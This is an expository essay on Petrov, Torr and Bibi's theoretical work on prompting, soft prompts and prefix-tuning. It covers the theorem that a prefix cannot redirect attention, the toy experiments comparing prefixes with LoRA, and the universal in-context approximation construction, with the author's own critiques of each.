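# Petrov, Torr and Bibi on what prompting and prefix-tuning can and cannot make a transformer do

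## What prompts, soft prompts, prefixes and fine-tuning change in a transformer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it receives. Most people who adapt a model to a task change only the text, by writing instructions and perhaps adding a few worked examples. The alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further. Fine-tuning costs more, requires access to the weights, and in its full form produces a separate copy of the model for every task.

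Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi of the University of Oxford wrote two theoretical papers on how much a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, posted in October 2023 and published at the ICLR conference in 2024, gave a mostly negative answer. Nothing placed before the user's text can change how a given part of the model divides its attention among the user's words, so such additions tend to bring out skills the model already has. Their other paper, posted in February 2024 and published at the ICML conference that year, found that a model with suitable fixed weights can still approximate any continuous function, given the right material in front of its input.

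The ICML paper grew out of a failed attempt to strengthen the ICLR one. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov describes looking for a pair of functions that no single transformer could express through its prompt alone. He found none, so he tried to prove the opposite. In October 2023, the ICLR paper called two of the methods described below "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 version replaced "strictly" with "potentially". Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence given to a Bayesian predictor and conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

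### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ entries, and looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector (a list of numbers). Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model also needs a position marker. In the simplified transformer that Petrov and colleagues analyse, this marker is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the sequence, attached to the end of the embedding. The resulting vector at position $i$ is $x_i$.

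These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP. Information moves between positions only in the attention part, which consists of one or more attention heads. Each head has three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. It multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies every $x_j$ by $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

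$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt{k}}\,(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)\right)}{\sum_{r=1}^{p} \exp\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt{k}}\,(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_r)\right)}$$

where $p$ is the number of positions, $k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $T$ is a positive constant that sharpens or flattens the result. The product $(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)$ is a single number, higher when query and key match better. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights given by position $i$ sum to 1. Three positions with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As $T$ grows, the best match takes nearly everything. The full set of these weights is the head's attention pattern, and the head's output at position $i$ is the average of the values under those weights:

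$$t_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

A layer with several heads adds their outputs together. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In the deterministic case, it appends the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the computation. In a model that generates text this way, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions.

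### What each method may alter

Here, the content is the user's input together with the model's response so far. A prompt is a sequence of ordinary vocabulary tokens placed before the content. In-context learning uses a prompt that describes a task or gives examples of it, and changes nothing else in the model.

A soft prompt occupies the same positions as an ordinary prompt, but its vectors need not belong to real tokens. Training adjusts these vectors, called virtual tokens, to make the desired responses as likely as possible, while the model's weights stay frozen. The virtual tokens enter at the model's first layer, and the model computes everything after that as usual. A prefix supplies learned vectors for those positions at every attention layer, replacing what the model would have computed there.

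Full fine-tuning can change any weight in the model, including the three matrices of every attention head. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes only chosen weight matrices, adding to each the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the thin matrices can have as few as 2,000 adjustable numbers in total, instead of a million.

| Method | What is set | Where it acts | Pretrained weights |
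|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Vocabulary tokens | Model's input | Unchanged |
| Soft prompt | Real-valued vectors | Model's input | Unchanged |
| Prefix | Real-valued vectors | Every attention layer | Unchanged |
| LoRA | Low-rank corrections | Chosen weight matrices | Changed within a narrow form |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Whole model | Free to change |

This table uses Petrov, Torr and Bibi's definition of a prefix, which differs slightly from the original. In *Prefix-Tuning*, the paper that introduced the method, Li and Liang (2021) treat the prefix as free activations at every layer. A footnote specifies that each activation is a key-value pair, with 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value in GPT-2, so they learn keys and values directly. Petrov and colleagues instead learn an input $s$ to the attention layer, which the model's own matrices turn into a key $W_K s$ and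 a value $W_V s$, so one vector determines both. Later papers use both definitions. *Towards Adaptive Prefix Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) has separate learned keys and values, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) has layer inputs.

In practice, the keys and values in the original prefix-tuning method are not quite independent either. Li and Liang found that optimising the prefix directly was unstable, so during training they generated it from a smaller matrix through an MLP. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show that using the MLP gives the keys and values a shared structure, and argue that this is a large part of why prefix-tuning works well. The shared structure still comes from a separately trained network, not from the model's own $W_K$ and $W_V$.

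Free keys and values can reproduce anything that a layer input can, and more, so a limit proved in the Oxford work for layer inputs does not automatically apply to the original method. The main limit on attention still applies, because the attention formula treats an additional key the same way wherever it came from. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) starts from free keys and values and derives the same form for a head's output, a blend of the original output and a learned modification.

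### The order of expressive power

A method's expressive power is the range of functions it can produce, whether or not training would find them. Petrov and colleagues rank prompting as less expressive than soft prompting, and soft prompting as less expressive than prefix-tuning.

Any prompt can be converted to an equivalent soft prompt by setting each virtual token to the embedding of the corresponding real token. Not every soft prompt has an equivalent prompt, because a virtual token can be any vector in the embedding space, while the vocabulary has only $V$ embeddings. Any soft prompt can likewise be converted to an equivalent prefix by running the model on the soft prompt and using the vectors it computes at those positions in each layer as the prefix. Not every prefix has an equivalent soft prompt, because a soft prompt's bottom-layer vectors determine all the vectors above them, while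 a prefix can set each layer's vectors independently.

The recording step works only because the soft prompt comes first. Its positions cannot attend to the user's text that follows, so the recorded vectors are the same for every input. If the soft prompt came after the user's text, its vectors in deeper layers would vary with that text, and no fixed set could replace them. For this reason, Petrov and colleagues leave open whether their limits hold for prompts and soft prompts placed at the end.

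Li and Liang had already given the same ranking. They trained GPT-2 to turn small tables of restaurant data into sentences and scored the results by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references. A prefix scored 69.7, slightly above full fine-tuning at 68.2, although it contained only about 250,000 numbers, compared with the model's 345 million. When they trained vectors only at the input, the best score was 62.2 with ten virtual tokens, and twenty gave 61.9. These scores were measured after training, so they reflect ease of optimisation as well as expressive power, but they suggest that a longer soft prompt is a poor substitute for access to the deeper layers.

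The ranking explains why a paper about prompting is mostly about prefixes, which few users of a language model ever touch. If no prefix can produce some effect, no soft prompt or ordinary prompt can either. But even if a prefix can produce a function, there may be no sequence of real tokens that can.

### One virtual token against one ordinary token

A larger input space is useful only if the model responds differently to different inputs in it. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer by hand to show that this is possible.

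If a deterministic model receives one token and generates $N$ more, the first token determines the rest, so a vocabulary of $V$ tokens yields at most $V$ completions. The ICLR paper's Theorem 1 states that for any $V$ and $N$ there is a transformer in which a single virtual token can select any of the $V^N$ possible completions. This transformer has embeddings of length $N$, one attention layer with two heads, and a three-layer MLP.

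The construction stores the target completion in the virtual token, with one entry per output position. Token number $Y$ is written as $(Y-1)/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 10 and completions of length 3, the target (4, 1, 7) becomes the virtual token (0.3, 0, 0.6). At every step, one head attends only to the virtual token and copies it, while the other attends only to the current position and copies its position marker. At the first position, the sum of the two heads' outputs is (0.3, 0, 0.6) + (1, 0, 0) = (1.3, 0, 0.6).

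The MLP subtracts 1 from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves (0.3, 0, 0). It then adds up the entries to get 0.3. To convert this sum into a token, it uses one line per token and picks the token whose line is highest at that value. The line for token $i$ is the tangent to the parabola $(x - 1/2)^2$ at $x = (i-1)/V$. The parabola lies above its tangent at $a$ by $(x-a)^2$, so the highest line at any $x$ is the one that touches the parabola nearest to $x$. At 0.3 the line for token 4 has height 0.04 and its two neighbours have height 0.03, so the model outputs token 4. At the next position the marker falls on the second entry, the sum is 0, and the output is token 1. At the third position the sum is 0.6 and the output is token 7. By changing three numbers, a user can obtain any of 1,000 completions from this model, compared with at most 10 by changing an ordinary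 token.

Theorem 2 concerns responses that depend on what the user writes. Let the user supply one token and the model answer with one. There are $V^V$ ways to assign an answer to every possible input, which for a vocabulary of 10 is ten billion, and one ordinary token in front of the input can select at most 10 of them. In another purpose-built transformer, with embeddings of length $V$, a single virtual token can select any of them. Its entry $j$ holds the answer to input token $j$, and the second head now copies the identity of the user's token instead of the position. (As printed, the theorem stores the answer $m(j)$ as $m(j)/V$, although the final layer expects $(m(j)-1)/V$. An entry meant for token 4 would then produce token 5. The encoding from Theorem 1 removes the slip and leaves the result intact.)

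Longer responses need more virtual tokens, and longer inputs need more layers. For inputs of two tokens, each entry of the virtual token must encode a table with an answer for each possible second token, so it must distinguish $V^V$ levels. With a vocabulary of $V = 32{,}000$ tokens, $V^V$ has about 144,000 digits, which is far beyond the precision of any number format used to run language models. Petrov acknowledges in the thesis that the theory ignores numerical precision.

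These transformers read a lookup table. The virtual token holds all the information about the task, and the attention heads retrieve it in the same way whatever the content is. A new task therefore never requires a new attention pattern over the content, so the theorems are compatible with the limit on attention, which applies to any pretrained model. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that this bears little resemblance to ordinary use. Models normally train on real tokens, not on tables packed into vectors, and anyone who already had a table of the right response to every input would not need a learning algorithm.

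Petrov, Torr and Bibi offer one piece of evidence from a trained model, in a footnote about LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When they started the model from each token in turn, it produced 24,426 distinct completions. When they varied a single virtual token instead, a non-exhaustive search found 46,812 distinct sequences of ten tokens. Petrov's thesis omits the first figure and compares the 46,812 with 32,000, the maximum for ordinary tokens at one completion each. Either comparison shows that varying a virtual token can produce more distinct outputs than varying an ordinary one, but the comparison with 32,000 is stronger because it does not depend on how many completions happened to coincide. Still, there are about $10^{45}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, and a count of distinct outputs is much weaker than the property in Theorem 1, that every output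 a user might choose has a virtual token that produces it.

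## Why a prefix cannot redirect attention, and which tasks it can still teach

The lookup-table transformers had weights chosen to suit their virtual tokens, but a prefix for a pretrained model has to work with the weights that training produced. Petrov and colleagues derive a limit on prefixes that applies to any attention head, whatever its weights.

### One head and one prefix vector

Let $e_{ij}$ be the exponential of the scaled score between positions $i$ and $j$, which is the numerator of the attention formula. Without a prefix, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight $A_{ij} = e_{ij} / \sum_{r=1}^{p} e_{ir}$. A prefix vector $s$ at position 0 adds one more key and therefore one more exponential, $e_{i0}$. The new weights are

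$$A'_{i0} = \frac{e_{i0}}{e_{i0} + \sum_{r=1}^{p} e_{ir}}, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{e_{i0} + \sum_{r=1}^{p} e_{ir}} \quad (j \geq 1)$$

The numerator for each content position is the same as before, because it depends only on $x_i$, $x_j$ and the head's own matrices. Only the denominator has grown, and it has grown equally for every content position. So

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - A'_{i0})\, A_{ij}$$

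Suppose two content positions have exponentials 3 and 1, so they receive attention of 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix with exponential 4 raises the total from 4 to 8, so the prefix gets 0.5 and the content positions get 0.375 and 0.125. A stronger prefix, with exponential 36, would take 0.9 and leave 0.075 and 0.025. The ratio between the two content positions is 3 to 1 in every case.

The head's output is the average of the values under these weights, which gives

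$$t'_i = A'_{i0}\, W_V s + (1 - A'_{i0})\, t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the output without the prefix. If the content values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the original output is (0.75, 0.25). With a prefix value of (2, 2) and half of the attention on the prefix, the output moves halfway towards (2, 2), to (1.375, 1.125). The content affects how far the output moves, because it affects $A'_{i0}$, but the point towards which it moves is always $W_V s$.

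For a single input, a prefix can produce the same output as redirected attention. Reversing the weights in the example would give an output of (0.25, 0.75), and a prefix with value (−0.25, 1.25) and half of the attention gives exactly that. But the same prefix is used for every input. If another input has the same scores but the two content values are swapped, reversed attention would give (0.75, 0.25), while the prefix gives (0, 1).

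Fine-tuning has no such restriction. The score depends on the two weight matrices through the product $H = W_Q^\top W_K$. A change $\Delta H$ adds $x_i^\top \Delta H\, x_j$ to the score, a different amount for each pair of positions. Fine-tuning can reverse the 3:1 ratio by lowering one scaled score by about 1.1 and raising the other by the same amount. It can also change the values by changing $W_V$.

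Petrov and colleagues checked the two formulas for a one-vector prefix on a first-layer head of LLaMA, and the predicted attention and outputs matched the real ones. This is a weak test, since the formulas follow directly from the definition of attention. The formulas assume that adding the prefix doesn't change the content vectors. That is true at the first layer if the prefix is at position 0, but an ordinary prompt moves the content to later positions, which changes its vectors in models that add an absolute position marker.

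*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the result and compares prefix-tuning with LLaMA-Adapter, a related method that normalises attention to the prefix and to the content separately. In LLaMA-Adapter, the content weights stay exactly as they were instead of shrinking as they do in prefix-tuning, and the prefix adds a term whose size a learned gate controls.

### Longer prefixes

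With $n$ prefix vectors $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the output becomes

$$t'_i = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A'_{i,s_m} W_V s_m + \left(1 - \sum_{m=1}^{n} A'_{i,s_m}\right) t_i$$

where $A'_{i,s_m}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to $s_m$. The content weights still shrink by a common factor. The added part is now a mixture of $n$ value vectors, and its direction can vary with the input, because different queries can divide their attention among the prefix vectors differently. The abstract of the ICLR paper mentions a "fixed direction", which is strictly true only for a prefix of length one.

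In practice, this freedom may go largely unused. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 on texts labelled by emotion, and measured how the last input token divided its attention among the ten vectors across many inputs. In the first layer the division was almost constant, so the ten vectors acted like one. Some other layers varied more, and in the third layer the attention to three of the vectors changed a lot from input to input. The researchers suggest the variation is limited because each vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that supplies a useful direction. If so, the original version of prefix-tuning, which learns keys and values separately, should be less limited, but they do not test this in the ICLR paper.

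Li and Liang had found that longer prefixes improved performance up to 200 vectors for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text. Beyond those lengths, performance fell slightly.

### The next layer

The limit applies to one layer at a time. A prefix in the first layer changes that layer's outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, so the second layer's attention can change. Petrov and colleagues examine this effect in two consecutive attention layers with no MLP, normalisation or residual connection (a path that carries a layer's input past it unchanged).

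Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to the first-layer prefix, and let $\mu$ be the prefix's value. The first layer's output at position $i$ is then $\alpha_i \mu + (1-\alpha_i)\, t_i$. With $H$ now standing for the second layer's matrix product, the second layer's score between $i$ and $j$, before scaling, is

$$(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, t_i^\top H t_j + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, \mu^\top H t_j + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\, t_i^\top H \mu + \alpha_i \alpha_j\, \mu^\top H \mu$$

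The product $t_i^\top H t_j$ is the pretrained match between the two positions, and the prefix can only scale it down. Each of the other products contains at most one of the two content vectors.

If every position gives the prefix the same share, the terms containing $t_i^\top H \mu$ and $\mu^\top H \mu$ add the same amount to the score of every $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The remaining prefix term, which contains $\mu^\top H t_j$, raises or lowers the score of each attended position by the same amount whichever position is attending. This can change which position gets the most attention. Suppose the second layer would have given two positions weights of 0.75 and 0.25, from scaled scores of 1.1 and 0. If every position gives the prefix a share of 0.5, those scores shrink to about 0.27 and 0. If the $\mu^\top H t_j$ term then adds 1 to the second position's scaled score, the weights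 become about 0.33 and 0.67.

Petrov and colleagues' conclusion that a prefix leaves the joint dependence on query and key unchanged is slightly too strong, because the shares can differ between positions. When they do, the term $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\, t_i^\top H \mu$ multiplies a number that depends on $j$ by a number that depends on $i$, and the pretrained score contained no such product. The first layer adds more of $\mu$ to some tokens than to others, and second-layer queries that match $\mu$ attend to those tokens more. This effect has a narrow form and works only if the pretrained $H$ responds to $\mu$, whereas fine-tuning can add $t_i^\top \Delta H\, t_j$ directly.

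The calculation becomes unwieldy with more layers and MLPs, so Petrov and colleagues argue informally about deeper models. They treat the prefix vectors as the trainable part of a larger network. In each head, a prefix vector interacts with one input position at a time, and only through a single number, the attention score. Content positions mix only through fixed weights, and the MLPs are fixed nonlinear functions. Alternating linear and nonlinear steps can produce very complex functions, so they do not rule out that a prefix could produce such functions in a deep model. They note that this would depend on the pretrained weights. For example, if an MLP with an all-zero weight matrix destroys the input information, no prefix can restore it.

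### Eliciting, combining and learning skills

Petrov and colleagues argue that prefix-tuning can work well in practice despite these limits because a model learns many ways to continue the same text during pretraining. After a complaint about a film, the next words could be more of the review, a label for its sentiment or a French translation. A prefix can push the model towards one of these skills, and may also be able to combine skills that the model has. Using a prefix to teach the model a skill it lacks should be much harder.

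They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch on simple tasks. The model sizes and prefix lengths in the table are from the ICLR version. The October 2023 version has a prefix length of 10 instead of 12 for the 40-layer model, with the same accuracies.

| Pretraining | Model | New target | Prefix length | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
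| Sort ascending | 1 layer, 1 head | Sort descending | 1 | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks | 1 layer, 4 heads | Each of the four | 1 | 90–98% | High, no figures given |
| Four tasks | 40 layers, 4 heads | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 12 | 93% | Not tested |
| Four tasks | 40 layers, 4 heads | Double histogram | 12 | 1% | Not tested |
| Four tasks | 4 layers, 4 heads | Double histogram | 12 | 0% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |
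| English–German word pairs | 4 layers, 4 heads | English–Spanish word pairs | 66 | 0.18% | 94.8% (rank-4 LoRA) |

In the sorting experiment, the model was pretrained on random sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order. It got the whole sorted sequence right 91% of the time. Its single attention head attended first to the smallest digits and then to larger ones. Full fine-tuning on descending order reversed this pattern. With a prefix instead, the head still attended to the zeros first, and the output was not sorted in either direction. Removing the prefix would restore the original model and its ability to sort in ascending order.

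The four tasks were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2 to every digit. Each made up a quarter of the pretraining examples, and nothing in the input indicated which one applied, so the one-layer model was right on each task about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector could select any one of them. Two of the four heads attended to the digits in order, one attended to large digits first and one to small digits first, so the model already had the attention patterns it needed.

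Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel and that the MLP selects one of the results. As evidence, they plot two randomly chosen dimensions of the attention layer's output for ten sequences, at the position where the task must be selected. Without a prefix, the points show no relation to the task the model then performs. With prefixes, they form one cluster per task. This is consistent with the prefix selecting the task, but a plot of two dimensions for ten sequences cannot show where in the model the selection happens.

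They tested new tasks with a longer prefix on a much deeper model, which had 40 layers. With the prefix, the model reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding 1, which combines two pretraining tasks. The double histogram task replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. It requires finding equal digits and counting them, which none of the pretraining tasks involves. A transformer with two layers and two heads can be built to do it exactly, but the 40-layer model reached only 1% accuracy with the prefix.

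On a four-layer model, Petrov and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA with exactly as many adjustable numbers as the 12-vector prefix. The LoRA reached 92% on the double histogram while the prefix stayed at 0%, so the prefix probably didn't fail because it has few adjustable numbers.

The word-pair experiment similarly compares the two methods on memorisation. A model that had memorised the German translations of 4,921 English words was trained to give the Spanish ones instead. With a prefix, it got about ten words right, all spelled the same in both languages, such as "solar" and "orbital". With LoRA, which used slightly fewer adjustable numbers and half the training steps, it learned nearly all of them. Accuracy was measured on the training words, so the prefix failed even to memorise the answers it was trained on.

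In further tests, no combination of depth (4, 16 or 32 layers) and prefix length (10, 50 or 100) taught the model the double histogram. Prefixes did teach a separate set of models to add 2 and to add 3. These models had been pretrained on seven tasks that included adding 1 but not adding 2 or 3, and a model can do both new tasks by adding 1 repeatedly.

A related task takes the first digit as a threshold $N$ and replaces every digit that occurs fewer than $N$ times with zero. This also requires counting, but the 16- and 32-layer models reached about 50% accuracy with the longest prefix. Petrov and colleagues were puzzled by this result and took it as a hint that combining known skills does not fully explain which tasks a prefix can teach. But the score may not be evidence of counting. If the sequences were ten random digits from 0 to 7, as in the sorting experiment, an answer of ten zeros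 would be correct about 51% of the time, because high thresholds are common and few digits meet them.

### Whether fixed attention explains the failures

The theorem shows that a prefix cannot produce a new attention pattern over the content within a layer, but a prefix may still teach a new task if the task doesn't need a new pattern. For example, a head that spread its attention evenly over ten input digits could pass on the count of each digit, and a suitable MLP could use those counts to sort the digits in ascending or descending order. The prefix failed because this model had learned to sort by attending to small digits first, and because its MLP was also fixed.

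The LoRA result also supports this. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the MLPs, which left every head's query and key matrices unchanged, and the model still learned the double histogram. Its attention may have changed in the deeper layers, whose inputs the MLPs affect, but a prefix can also change attention there. In the October 2023 version, they wrote that the prefix failed on this task because the task "required novel attention patterns". In the ICLR version, they still report the failure but omit that explanation. They also weaken the general claim about completely new tasks from "cannot learn" to "may not".

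Evidence from larger models also raises doubts about the explanation. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but that the prefixes still performed badly. This is compatible with the theorem, since a longer prefix takes more attention away from the content and can alter the inputs of deeper layers. But it suggests that something other than fixed attention is limiting performance. Genewein and colleagues derive their limits on prompting from the tasks a model saw in pretraining, and they tested their theory on LSTMs as well as transformers. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, have no attention heads, so a limit that applies to them must have another cause.

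Some prefixes may fail only because their training went badly. In the tests at different depths, the 32-layer model with a prefix of length 50 did not learn three of the four tasks it had been pretrained on, although shorter and longer prefixes did. Petrov and colleagues ran that model only once per setting because of the cost. They suggest that prefix-tuning could reveal which skills a model has, since a failed prefix probably means a missing skill, but here the prefix failed even though the model had the skills.

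I think the experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one about new tasks. They suggest that, in these small models, training a prefix reliably brought out existing skills but was a poor way to add new ones, even when changing equally few weights worked well.

Petrov and colleagues say that they mostly studied toy problems and that the limits may not carry over to large pretrained models. They also leave open when prefix-tuning could approximate any function, and whether prompts placed after the user's text can do more than prompts placed before it. Li and Liang found that trained vectors placed between the input and the response worked less well than a prefix. This does not settle the second question, because their vectors were fixed at every layer, while those of an ordinary prompt in the same place are not.

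## How a prefix can make one fixed model approximate any function

The prefixes in those experiments had to work with weights trained on a few simple tasks. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) instead chose the weights to suit the prefix. They proved by construction that a transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix. The paper includes no training or experiments, as Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) note in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*.

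### Choosing the weights before the function

A type of model is a universal approximator for a class of functions if, for every function $f$ in the class and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, some choice of weights keeps the model within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every input. Proofs that ordinary neural networks are universal approximators date back to 1989. In those proofs, the weights are chosen after the function and the error, and a harder function or a smaller error may need a larger network.

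Someone who prompts a model cannot change its weights, so Petrov defines universal in-context approximation by fixing the weights first, reversing the usual order. For every $f$ and every $\varepsilon$, there must then be a prompt or prefix that brings this one model within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, and only the prompt or prefix can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) had already proved a weaker version, in which the desired precision must be fixed before the weights are chosen. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite but enormous number of possible functions. The prompt identifies the desired function by its number, and the transformer looks up that function's output for the input.

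A smaller error $\varepsilon$ needs a finer grid, and therefore a different and deeper transformer. For sequences of $T$ vectors in $m$ dimensions, Petrov and colleagues give a depth of order $T\varepsilon^{-m}$. The prompt length is the same for every function, even a constant one. The guarantee covers only the average error over all inputs, so the model may be far off on a few of them.

### Control points on a sphere

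Petrov and colleagues avoid the enormous table by having attention interpolate. They pick $N$ places in the input space, called control points, and store the target function's value at each one. For a new input $x$, the model averages the stored values and gives the most weight to the nearest control points:

$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda\, x^\top p_k)\, f(p_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda\, x^\top p_k)}$$

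Here $p_k$ is a control point, and $\lambda > 0$ sets how sharply the weight falls off with distance. An attention head computes this softmax average, with $\lambda x^\top p_k$ as the score and $f(p_k)$ as the value.

The formula works only if a larger dot product means a closer point, which is not true in general. For the input (1, 0), a control point at (3, 0) has a dot product of 3, while a control point at (1, 0) itself has only 1. So the construction keeps all inputs and control points on the sphere $S^m$, the set of vectors with $m+1$ entries and length 1. There the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and is highest when they coincide. The normalisation layers in real transformers also put vectors on a sphere, which makes the restriction less artificial.

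The simplest case is the circle, $S^1$. The theorem assumes $m \geq 8$, but the mechanism is the same. Suppose the target is $f = \cos\theta$, $\lambda = 5$, and the control points are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For an input at 0°, the four exponentials are about 148, 1, 0.007 and 1, so the first control point gets 99% of the weight and the output is 0.99. An input at 45° is equally close to two control points, where the target is 1 and 0, so the output is 0.50 instead of the correct 0.71.

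| Control points | $\lambda$ | Output at 0° (true value 1.00) | Output at 45° (true value 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Going from four points to eight fixes most of the error at 45° but makes the output at 0° worse, because the average now includes neighbouring points with lower values. Adding still more points only evens out the error, until the output is about 0.89 times the true value everywhere. Removing this smoothing requires a larger $\lambda$, but the sharper average then needs more points. With $\lambda = 50$ and only eight points, the output at 22.5° is the plain average of the values at the two neighbouring points, 0.85 instead of 0.92.

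The proof has the same two parts. The first makes $\lambda$ large enough that smoothing adds an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$. The second then uses enough control points that having only finitely many adds at most another $\varepsilon/2$.

### One attention head

An ordinary attention head can compute this average if its vectors have $3(m+1)$ entries, arranged in three blocks. An input token has $x$ in the first block and zeros elsewhere. Prefix vector $k$ has zeros in the first block, $\lambda p_k$ in the second and $f(p_k)$ in the third. The head's fixed matrices compare the first block of the attending token with the second block of each prefix vector, and copy the prefix vector's third block as the value.

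Because the location and the value sit in separate blocks, one vector can set its key and its value independently. In the ICLR paper, the researchers had suspected that having to set both with one vector limited trained prefixes. The sharpness $\lambda$ is also part of the prefix, so greater precision doesn't require changing the model. Petrov and colleagues think this could explain why other researchers found that learned prefixes have larger norms than token embeddings.

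Input tokens have a value of zero in this head, but they could still draw attention away from the control points. To prevent this, the paper sets the score between two input tokens to $M$ times their dot product, where $M$ is a very large negative number. This works for a token attending to itself, but if two tokens are more than 90° apart, their dot product is negative, so the score becomes large and positive and the output shrinks towards zero. Setting $M = 0$ fixes this. Each input token then adds only 1 to the softmax denominator, while a control point close to the input adds nearly $e^\lambda$, so a large $\lambda$ makes the attention lost to input tokens negligible.

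### From single tokens to sequences

One such head applies the same function to each token separately. In most tasks, the right output depends on several tokens at once. To handle these, Petrov and colleagues use a version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which builds functions of many variables out of functions of one variable and addition. In this version, by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber, any function of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 can take the form

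$$f(x_1, \dots, x_d) = g\left(3\sum_{p=1}^{d} 3^{-p}\, \psi(x_p)\right)$$

where $\psi$ is the same for every $f$, and only $g$ depends on the task. The sum packs all the inputs into one number, much as one could interleave the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 to get 0.2751.

For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the first attention layer applies $\psi$ to every entry. MLPs multiply the results by the right powers of 3, and the second attention layer adds them up into a single number $R$. Each of the next $T$ layers then uses its own prefix to compute the output for one position from $R$. The construction therefore has $T+2$ layers with one head each, whatever the precision. In his thesis, Petrov reduces this to three layers, either by putting $T$ heads in the last layer or by having a single head compute all the outputs. The function that the single head must approximate can be very steep, which would require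 a long prefix.

This part of the proof has a gap because both the paper and the thesis treat $\psi$ as a function with bounded slope, which an attention head can approximate. In fact, $\psi$ must jump between values, because it takes values only in the Cantor set, which contains no intervals. An attention head's output changes continuously, so it cannot stay close to $\psi$ on both sides of a jump. A simple repair is to use wider vectors and have one layer collect all the input tokens at every position, without packing them into one number. Each output is then a continuous function of the collected vector, so the single-head result applies. The depth still doesn't depend on the precision, but the width now grows with $T$.

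### How long the prefix must be

For functions whose slope is at most some constant, Petrov and colleagues also give a prefix length that is always sufficient for a single head. It grows as

$$N \sim \varepsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$$

The exponent comes from combining two estimates. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and the number of control points to grow as $(\lambda^{1+m/2}/\varepsilon)^{2(m+1)}$. Substituting the first into the second gives $1/\varepsilon$ an exponent of $(5+2m)(2m+2)$, which expands to the exponent above.

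Ordinary training needs about $\varepsilon^{-m}$ parameters for the same task. At $m = 8$, halving the error multiplies that number by $2^8$, or 256. It multiplies the prefix bound by $2^{378}$, a 114-digit number. Petrov and colleagues say their bound may not be tight, and leave open whether prefix-tuning needs more parameters than training.

A more direct count shows that the bound is far from tight. Placing control points so that every input is within a distance $r$ of at least one takes on the order of $r^{-m}$ points. On the sphere, $x^\top p = 1 - \lVert x-p\rVert^2/2$, so any control point more than $2r$ away scores at least $1.5\lambda r^2$ below the nearest one. Together, these distant points get at most $N e^{-1.5\lambda r^2}$ of the attention, and a $\lambda$ of order $\log(1/r)/r^2$ makes this as small as needed. The output is then essentially an average of target values from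 within $2r$ of the input, so the error is proportional to $r$. About $\varepsilon^{-m}$ control points are therefore enough, the same growth as for ordinary training.

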